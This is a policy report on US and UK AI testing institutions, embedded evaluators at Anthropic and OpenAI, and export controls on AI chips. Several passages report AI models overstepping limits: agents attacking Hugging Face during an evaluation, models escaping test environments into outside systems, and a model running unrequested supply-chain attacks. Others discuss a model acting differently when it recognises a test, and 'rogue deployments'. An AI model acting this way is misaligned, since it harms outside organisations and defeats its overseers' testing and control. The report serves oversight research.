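UK AISI's influence comes largely from its people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer reports that the institute shares its work with other regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in recent safety documents, credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. That comparison is limited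 evidence, because companies decide whom to credit and the American centre may have reported its findings privately. Influence that depends on individuals is also fragile, since the next prime minister may want a different adviser.

The American centre's best chance to guide a decision with its test results came in mid-2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre, then called CAISI, belonged to the same department. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the model went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do.

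By Transformer's account, the centre had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, and none of them worked at the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

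This account depends on unnamed sources and on other journalists' reports of private meetings, and Transformer says only that the evaluations "seem" to have had little influence. A test also cannot settle the matter by itself. It may show that a model can break into a power company's network, but politicians should decide whether preventing this is worth the harm to hospitals that use the model, or to relations with allies.

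The problem was that nobody had to read the centre's findings or explain a decision that ignored them. The centre also could not publish its reports, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the government had restricted the models because they were dangerous or because Anthropic was out of favour.

The centre had the expertise to find out what a model could do but lacked the authority to oblige anyone to respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press offers as a comparison, has both. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and then sets safety standards.

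Congress could also require the Commerce Department to respond to CAISSI's recommendations, without giving the centre the power to make rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot order changes, but when it makes a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days. A similar duty for AI, with a much shorter deadline and a copy to Congress, would have required the Commerce Department to explain its decision on Mythos in light of the centre's evidence, though the department could still have overruled the centre.

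### Closer to the White House

The administration has chosen to bring the centre's leaders closer to the president. In October it was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

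This has some merit. IFP thinks a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet would matter more than a bigger budget, and the Mythos affair supports that view. But IFP also wants the centre to have autonomy, and an informal arrangement provides none. An official who depends on the president's staff for access may hold back findings the staff would rather not hear.

A second body now covers the same subject. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, who might help with hiring. At its first meeting in mid-October,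 the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study cyberattacks, biological threats and the control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState.

The Force must report within 120 days, by about February 2027. Its most interesting assignment is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* attributes this to press reports of the charter. Clayton also hopes that rules will emerge through dialogue, and mentions the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models. But the Federal Reserve can see banks' books because the law gives its examiners the right to inspect them.

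Representative Lori Trahan objects that the Force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. The Force also has to carry out the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Clayton said after the first meeting that the Force had a plan to implement these promises, but in November the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor them.

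Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asks what government testers are for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit or dismiss an evaluator it hires, but it can't dismiss the government. A government office can also use the same test to compare all the companies, and it can see secret intelligence about foreign companies. These advantages are of little use if the government makes decisions without involving the office.

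### Writing the centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre's current work a basis in law. According to Transformer, this would help the centre survive a hostile administration and attract staff who want job security. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that, with $20 million, the centre could do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale. The bill is modest, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

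A law that only describes the centre's tasks would not have kept Burns in his job or the assessments in print. A more specific law could require the centre to publish its assessments within a fixed time, except for passages that would help an attacker, and to send Congress the full versions. It could also fix the director's term and require the president to give reasons for ending it early.

Such protections can fail. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. A duty to publish is probably more robust, because Congress and the courts can notice a missing report and demand it, whoever the director is.

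### Where the centre should sit

The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private organisations that audit AI companies. A frontier company would have to hire a licensed auditor, though it could ignore the auditor's advice. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls only for a study of moving the centre.

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered going further and placing the centre in the Department of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning that an American company's best product is unsafe. The same conflict exists in the centre's instructions, which are both to test American models and to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The Department of Energy has experience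 in national security and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

IFP would leave the centre in the Commerce Department, which also contains NIST's laboratories, the government's main experts on semiconductors, and BIS. IFP wants the centre to advise on export controls for AI models, the kind of decision it was left out of in the case of Mythos. Advising is easier from inside the same department, though Mythos shows that the centre may still not be consulted. A move would also take up about a year of managers' attention at an office that has had three leaders since April. The Department of Energy seems unlikely to offer anything in the near term that would justify this.

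A clearer division of work would cost less. IFP suggests that the president name the Commerce Department as the lead on frontier AI and make the centre the hub that runs general tests and passes the results on:

- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks.
- The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would handle cyberattacks, and the former would also help companies protect their networks.
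- The Treasury would handle risks to the financial system.
- The intelligence agencies would follow Chinese companies from a single joint unit, and help American companies catch spies.

With this division, a virologist at a health agency would not have to learn how to test a language model, and the centre would not have to employ every kind of specialist. Since IFP wrote its report, the administration has added coordinators instead. Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton now each have some claim to direct the government's work on frontier AI, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability might not know which of them to call.

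### A select committee of Congress

A president who does not like the centre's findings can ignore them, and nobody else currently has a right to see them. The joint select committee that Marsh proposes would help. He argues that the existing committees with the best claim to oversee AI, Commerce in the Senate and Science in the House, are too large and overburdened, and that AI affects the work of every other committee. A small joint committee could bring together the best-informed members of both chambers, question company leaders under subpoena, and discuss classified or commercially secret material in private. He also expects Congress to be steadier than the executive branch, whose priorities can change completely every four years.

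The two chambers can create such a committee by a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, though a minority of senators might still hold it up. The committee could not order a company to do anything, and an administration that wanted to withhold the centre's reports could fight a subpoena for months.

Congress solved a similar problem in 1946 by creating a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and requiring the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The same words in a law about CAISSI would give Marsh's proposed committee a right to the centre's results without a subpoena each time, though the president would have to sign that law. Critics later came to see the atomic committee as a promoter of nuclear power rather than a check on it, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. The two-year limit Marsh suggests for his committee would leave less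 time for this to happen.

### Capture, misuse and concentrated power

A testing office has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of these people have worked at the companies that build the models. Some will hope to go back. The usual conflict-of-interest rules would help: no shares in AI companies, no work on a former employer's models, and a waiting period before taking a job with a company they have tested. Marsh's advice to recruit from universities and non-profits as well as industry would also help. Barring everyone who has worked at a frontier company would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people most able to notice when a report leaves something out. The companies can also threaten to withdraw from voluntary agreements if they find the office too demanding, and a legal right of access would remove that threat.

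Political misuse already looks less hypothetical. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. A president could use a secret test as a pretext to punish a company he disliked, or suppress a test that embarrassed a friend. Publication and a bipartisan committee would make both harder.

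Marsh accepts that more expertise could make the government worse, by helping bad regulation pass or helping the executive branch take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor risk, partly because he trusts American institutions to withstand a coup. He wrote this in December 2025, before the administration removed Burns and stopped the assessments. Those events weaken the case for his confidence in the institutions, but they do not justify leaving the government ignorant. The president's staff could restrict Mythos without the centre's experts, so having fewer experts would not have restrained them.

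The risk would grow if one office could test a model, keep the result secret and order the company to shut the model down. Congress can avoid this by limiting CAISSI to testing and reporting, and giving any power to restrict a model to officials who must publish their reasons and defend them in court.

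## Checking inside the companies

An office that only reads company reports must take most of them on trust. To check them, outsiders can test a model before release, audit the company at intervals, or work inside it for weeks or months as embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. The table shows how these checks work in the United States, or would work under the laws and bills described below.

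| | Test before release | Audit at intervals | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own donors |
| Who chooses the checker | The government, if the company agrees to a test | The company, perhaps from a list of licensed auditors | The company |
| What the checker sees | How the model behaves | Records and procedures | Internal models, documents and staff, within agreed limits |
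| Who gets the findings | The company and government agencies | The company, and officials if the law says so | The company, then the public after redactions |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic under the draft federal act | Bad publicity |

At present companies have the most say over the check that goes deepest.

### Testing a model before release

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model will usually refuse to plan an attack, but its refusal doesn't show what it could do for someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

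The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that month also let testers work in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. A weapons expert can then ask a model questions that would give away secrets on an ordinary network. The total of 40 doesn't show how many evaluations found a serious danger, and since June the public has mostly had no way to find out.

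UK AISI publishes more. In one of its 2026 studies, a model must complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. The best result was initially 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, and later 6 in 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain a good part of the rise. If nine successes were spread at random across the twenty attempts, the second ten would include six or more almost one time in five.

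A long chain of steps also magnifies small improvements. If every step had the same independent chance of success *p*, the model would complete all 32 with probability *p*^32. Finishing 3 times in 10 requires *p* ≈ 0.963, and 6 times in 10 requires *p* ≈ 0.984, so cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the number of complete attacks. A model with a 90% chance at each step would finish only about 3 attempts in 100. Testers should also report the number of steps completed, because if they counted only complete attacks, they would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

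UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets lay outside the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and customers get a model with the filters on. Still, the test showed a model going beyond its instructions, which is harder to plan for than a model attacking when told to, as in the network study.

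A test before release may come months after the company began using the model internally, and the tester doesn't see how the company has used it. Testers also have little time. A Trump executive order calls on frontier companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, points out that assessing a model that quickly would take massive public-sector expertise.

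### Audits at intervals

An auditor examines the company rather than one model, comparing what staff did over a year with what the company promised. This can reveal, for example, that staff skipped a test between two releases.

METR tried something close to an audit in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed participating companies on a schedule that did not depend on their releases. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It used its own tests and information the companies shared.

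In Illinois, SB 315 will make yearly independent audits compulsory from 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on who does the checking. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to it. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in court if sued over harm from their models. This would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the least demanding certifier.

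Under the draft Great American AI Act, a licence from CAISSI could show that an auditor is competent, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year.

Economists have tested a remedy for this in another industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by other inspectors. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited polluted less. CAISSI could assign licensed AI auditors in the same way, though so few organisations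 are qualified that choosing at random would make little difference for some years.

Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' one-page September agreement. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company could keep its promise with a thorough yearly audit or a six-week study of one topic. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

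### Two trials at OpenAI

Before anyone signed the accord, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had worked inside OpenAI twice. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed on the premises.

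The researchers found several weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Readers of the summary therefore had to trust OpenAI about any redactions and about the fixes.

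The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, published on 26 August, gave outsiders a closer look at a single event. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six days there over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their report on an incomplete record.

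The researchers worked out from the transcripts that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Three people reading only those messages, eight hours a day for six days, would each have had to read eight a minute. The researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and reported that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time on site would have helped, but investigating a thousand agents will also require better tools.

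OpenAI redacted information that was not public. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. But evaluators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to soften their criticism, and the researchers acknowledged, according to The Indian Express, that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted and redacted the report.

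### The promises of September and the terms since

In his September essay, Amodei offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report published in The Times of Israel. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

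Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question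 a redaction without revealing what it covers.

This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them share their conclusions. In its November report, METR used its right to discuss redactions by telling readers how much evidence was missing.

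OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic, where SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, also work.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval, subject to redactions |
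| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Models' abilities and behaviour, including under attack | Limited rights so far |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with an account of what redactions left out |
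| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings, except on models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some lessons, though the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

These projects are useful, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI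 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, but it gives the company a say in whether its employees' complaints reach the public.

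In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi points to a more basic gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI presents the projects as support for its obligations under the White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed the same week that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has ruled on the claim. An audit of how OpenAI handled all its incidents could settle it, but a study of one training run or one set of tests would not.

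### How checks go wrong

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 2025, Scale AI's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* described an attempt to repeat an Anthropic experiment that gave a model both a motive and the means to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 identified the scenario as a test unprompted, and did so again after the testers changed all the names. The testers then added ordinary emails and made the clues subtler until the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The model may have been fooled, or it may have still suspected a test without writing that down.

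In Anthropic's own version, which asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, the model said it thought so 65% of the time. Suppose a model recognises 65% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. Testers would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.35 × 10% = 3.5%, about a third of the rate in everyday use. They can check for this by comparing test results with logs of the model's everyday work, which outside testers rarely have but embedded evaluators may. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal use among the things the pilot will examine, and notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation changes a model's behaviour.

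Some tests caused damage in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models got out of test environments that staff believed were sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. Government testers face the same danger, particularly with models whose safeguards the developer has removed. They should record every connection that leaves the test environment and stop the test if they see an unexpected one, so that they detect a breach before the victim does.

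The organisations that check AI companies can also become targets. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an obvious target for spies.

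Access that a company gives voluntarily can end at any time. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, using access with relaxed filters. Shortly afterwards Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests, which may well be true. But an evaluator who had just published unfavourable findings would have had no more protection from losing access than OpenAI did.

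Evaluators can also depend on the companies financially. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a requirement Accenture plainly doesn't meet. Goodfire's position is awkward too, since Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

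According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore survive financially without a company's goodwill, but it cannot do evaluations without access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

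METR's record suggests that this pressure can be resisted. In May it publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the survey behind that report covered only 16 employees. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17% of staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

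Employees who help evaluators may run a greater risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, reportedly over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give the researchers' colleagues a reason to tell future evaluators less.

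### Starting without a law

Ramos thinks Amodei's proposals could be an attempt to head off government regulation. She asks who will select the embedded evaluators, and argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society accepts. She wants an independent public institution with the staff and money to monitor the market. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution makes the narrower complaint that outside auditing is a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the companies settle and publish their commitments.

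Voluntary pilots were better than waiting for a law, since even the SAFE AI Act delays most of its provisions by 18 months. METR's findings about Anthropic reached Congress in November 2026 because Anthropic had given METR access. The pilots also provide practical experience that legislators would otherwise lack. Anthropic has shown that a company can give up its veto without obvious harm, and OpenAI's pilots will show how much an assessor misses when the company chooses which employees the assessor can meet.

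Ramos is right, however, that companies will keep choosing their examiners and the questions until someone else has the authority to choose them. Congress could begin with the minimum conditions in the evaluators' letter, which has been signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A short law could guarantee that evaluators may always disclose that a company has redacted something and may speak to any employee in private. It could also require a company that ends an evaluator's access to tell CAISSI why.

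## Enforcing export controls on AI chips

The US government has much more authority over AI chips than over AI models. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced AI chips from the United States to China, while AI companies can turn away outside evaluators. Enforcing the licence requirement is hard, because BIS has to find out what buyers do with the chips in countries where it has few staff and no police powers.

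### How a chip comes under control

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Multiplying by bit length makes different chips comparable, because most do about half as many operations a second when the numbers are twice as long. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation, using the makers' specifications.

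| Chip | Approximate TPP | Licence policy for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the dividing line. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches data from its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's chip qualifies by less than 1%.

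A fixed threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just under it. The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processor as a controlled chip but slower connections. BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later, and Nvidia produced the H20. It calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running trained models.

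The main changes since then have gone in both directions:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China advanced AI chips and equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the performance test to cover chips like the A800.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS makes foundries check who designed the chips they produce. It also publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration announces in May it will not enforce.
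- April 2025: The administration stops sales of the H20 to China, then allows them again three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes.
- January 2026: BIS opens the way for H200 sales to China.
- November 2026: BIS extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How BIS judges a licence application

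The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start by assuming they will refuse. Case-by-case review has no such default, so the result depends much more on who judges the application and how carefully.

To get case-by-case review for an H200 or a similar chip, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

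- shipments of that model to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

The first two conditions protect American supply, and the laboratory test confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the application states. Only the third condition concerns what happens to the chips in China, and BIS relies on the buyer to carry it out.

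Under the policy, BIS reviews an H200 sale to a company in Beijing case by case but, oddly, presumes it will deny the same sale to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published some of them. Companies had applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). For all the approved chips to be exported lawfully, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million of the same models to American customers.

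The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, and the department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

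There are other reasons to doubt the review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. One approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty office at its listed address, which a single visit would have revealed, and the managers of the industrial park had no record of the company. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, which relays a New York Times investigation, adds that two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front for firms linked to a restricted private equity group, though this is unproven.

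Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. None had shipped by May, and in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Nvidia has since decided on its own to stop shipping them, but the licensing policy still allows the sales.

This policy remained in place after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September. The Commerce Department was still relying on the January rule in November, and more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips out of China.

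### Checking buyers with a small staff

BIS can check a buyer before it grants a licence and again after the chips arrive. Officers may visit the address, look for the equipment and compare serial numbers with the exporter's records. In China, they can make these visits only with the commerce ministry's cooperation. If BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which requires exporters to take extra care. Companies that threaten national security go on the Entity List, and exporters then need a licence to sell them controlled goods.

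Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. This budget covers controls on every kind of sensitive export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Each year in the mid-2020s, BIS handled roughly 40,000 licence applications and made somewhat more than a thousand checks on foreign buyers. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. Even if these officers had made every check themselves, each would have averaged only about two a week.

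Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, calls BIS "chronically understaffed and underfunded" in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025). He also sees a conflict inside the Commerce Department, which has to promote American exports as well as restrict them. More money would not resolve that conflict. If Kessler did press his staff to approve sales, a larger staff would have felt the same pressure.

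### What the smuggling estimates and court cases show

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had only press reports and other partial public evidence. Fist is also an author of IFP's recommendations, so the estimate and the call for stricter controls are not independent.

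Court cases give firmer figures, but only for people the government has caught.

| Date and state | Defendants | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people behind a company called ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of chips, allegedly routed through Singapore and Malaysia from 2022 |
| October 2025, Texas | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, who pleaded guilty | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly exported in eight months |
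| November 2025, Florida | Four people | 400 older A100 chips, allegedly shipped; agents stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s |
| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder | Servers worth at least $510 million, allegedly diverted to China within a few weeks in 2025 |

The New York case makes the higher estimates easier to believe. If a server costs about $40,000 for each chip inside it, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. Eleven such shipments in a year would reach the think tank's median. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to deceive people who came to check that the real ones were still there, so an inspection of the right building can apparently still miss the diversion.

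Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025, five months before Hsu pleaded guilty, that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

In half a year, BIS approved more than six times as many chips for export to China as the median estimate of the number smuggled in a year. Tencent's approvals alone exceeded that estimate. A government that wanted to keep these chips out of China would need to look at its own licences as well as at smuggling, although it can cancel a licence before the chips leave, an option it doesn't have with smuggled shipments.

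### From suspicion to punishment

A case may begin with a tip, an odd shipping record or a failed visit. BIS agents can then demand documents, stop a shipment and interview the exporter. If they suspect a deliberate offence, they work with the Justice Department, which brings criminal charges. BIS itself can impose civil penalties, ban a company from handling American exports, or add a foreign buyer to the Entity List.

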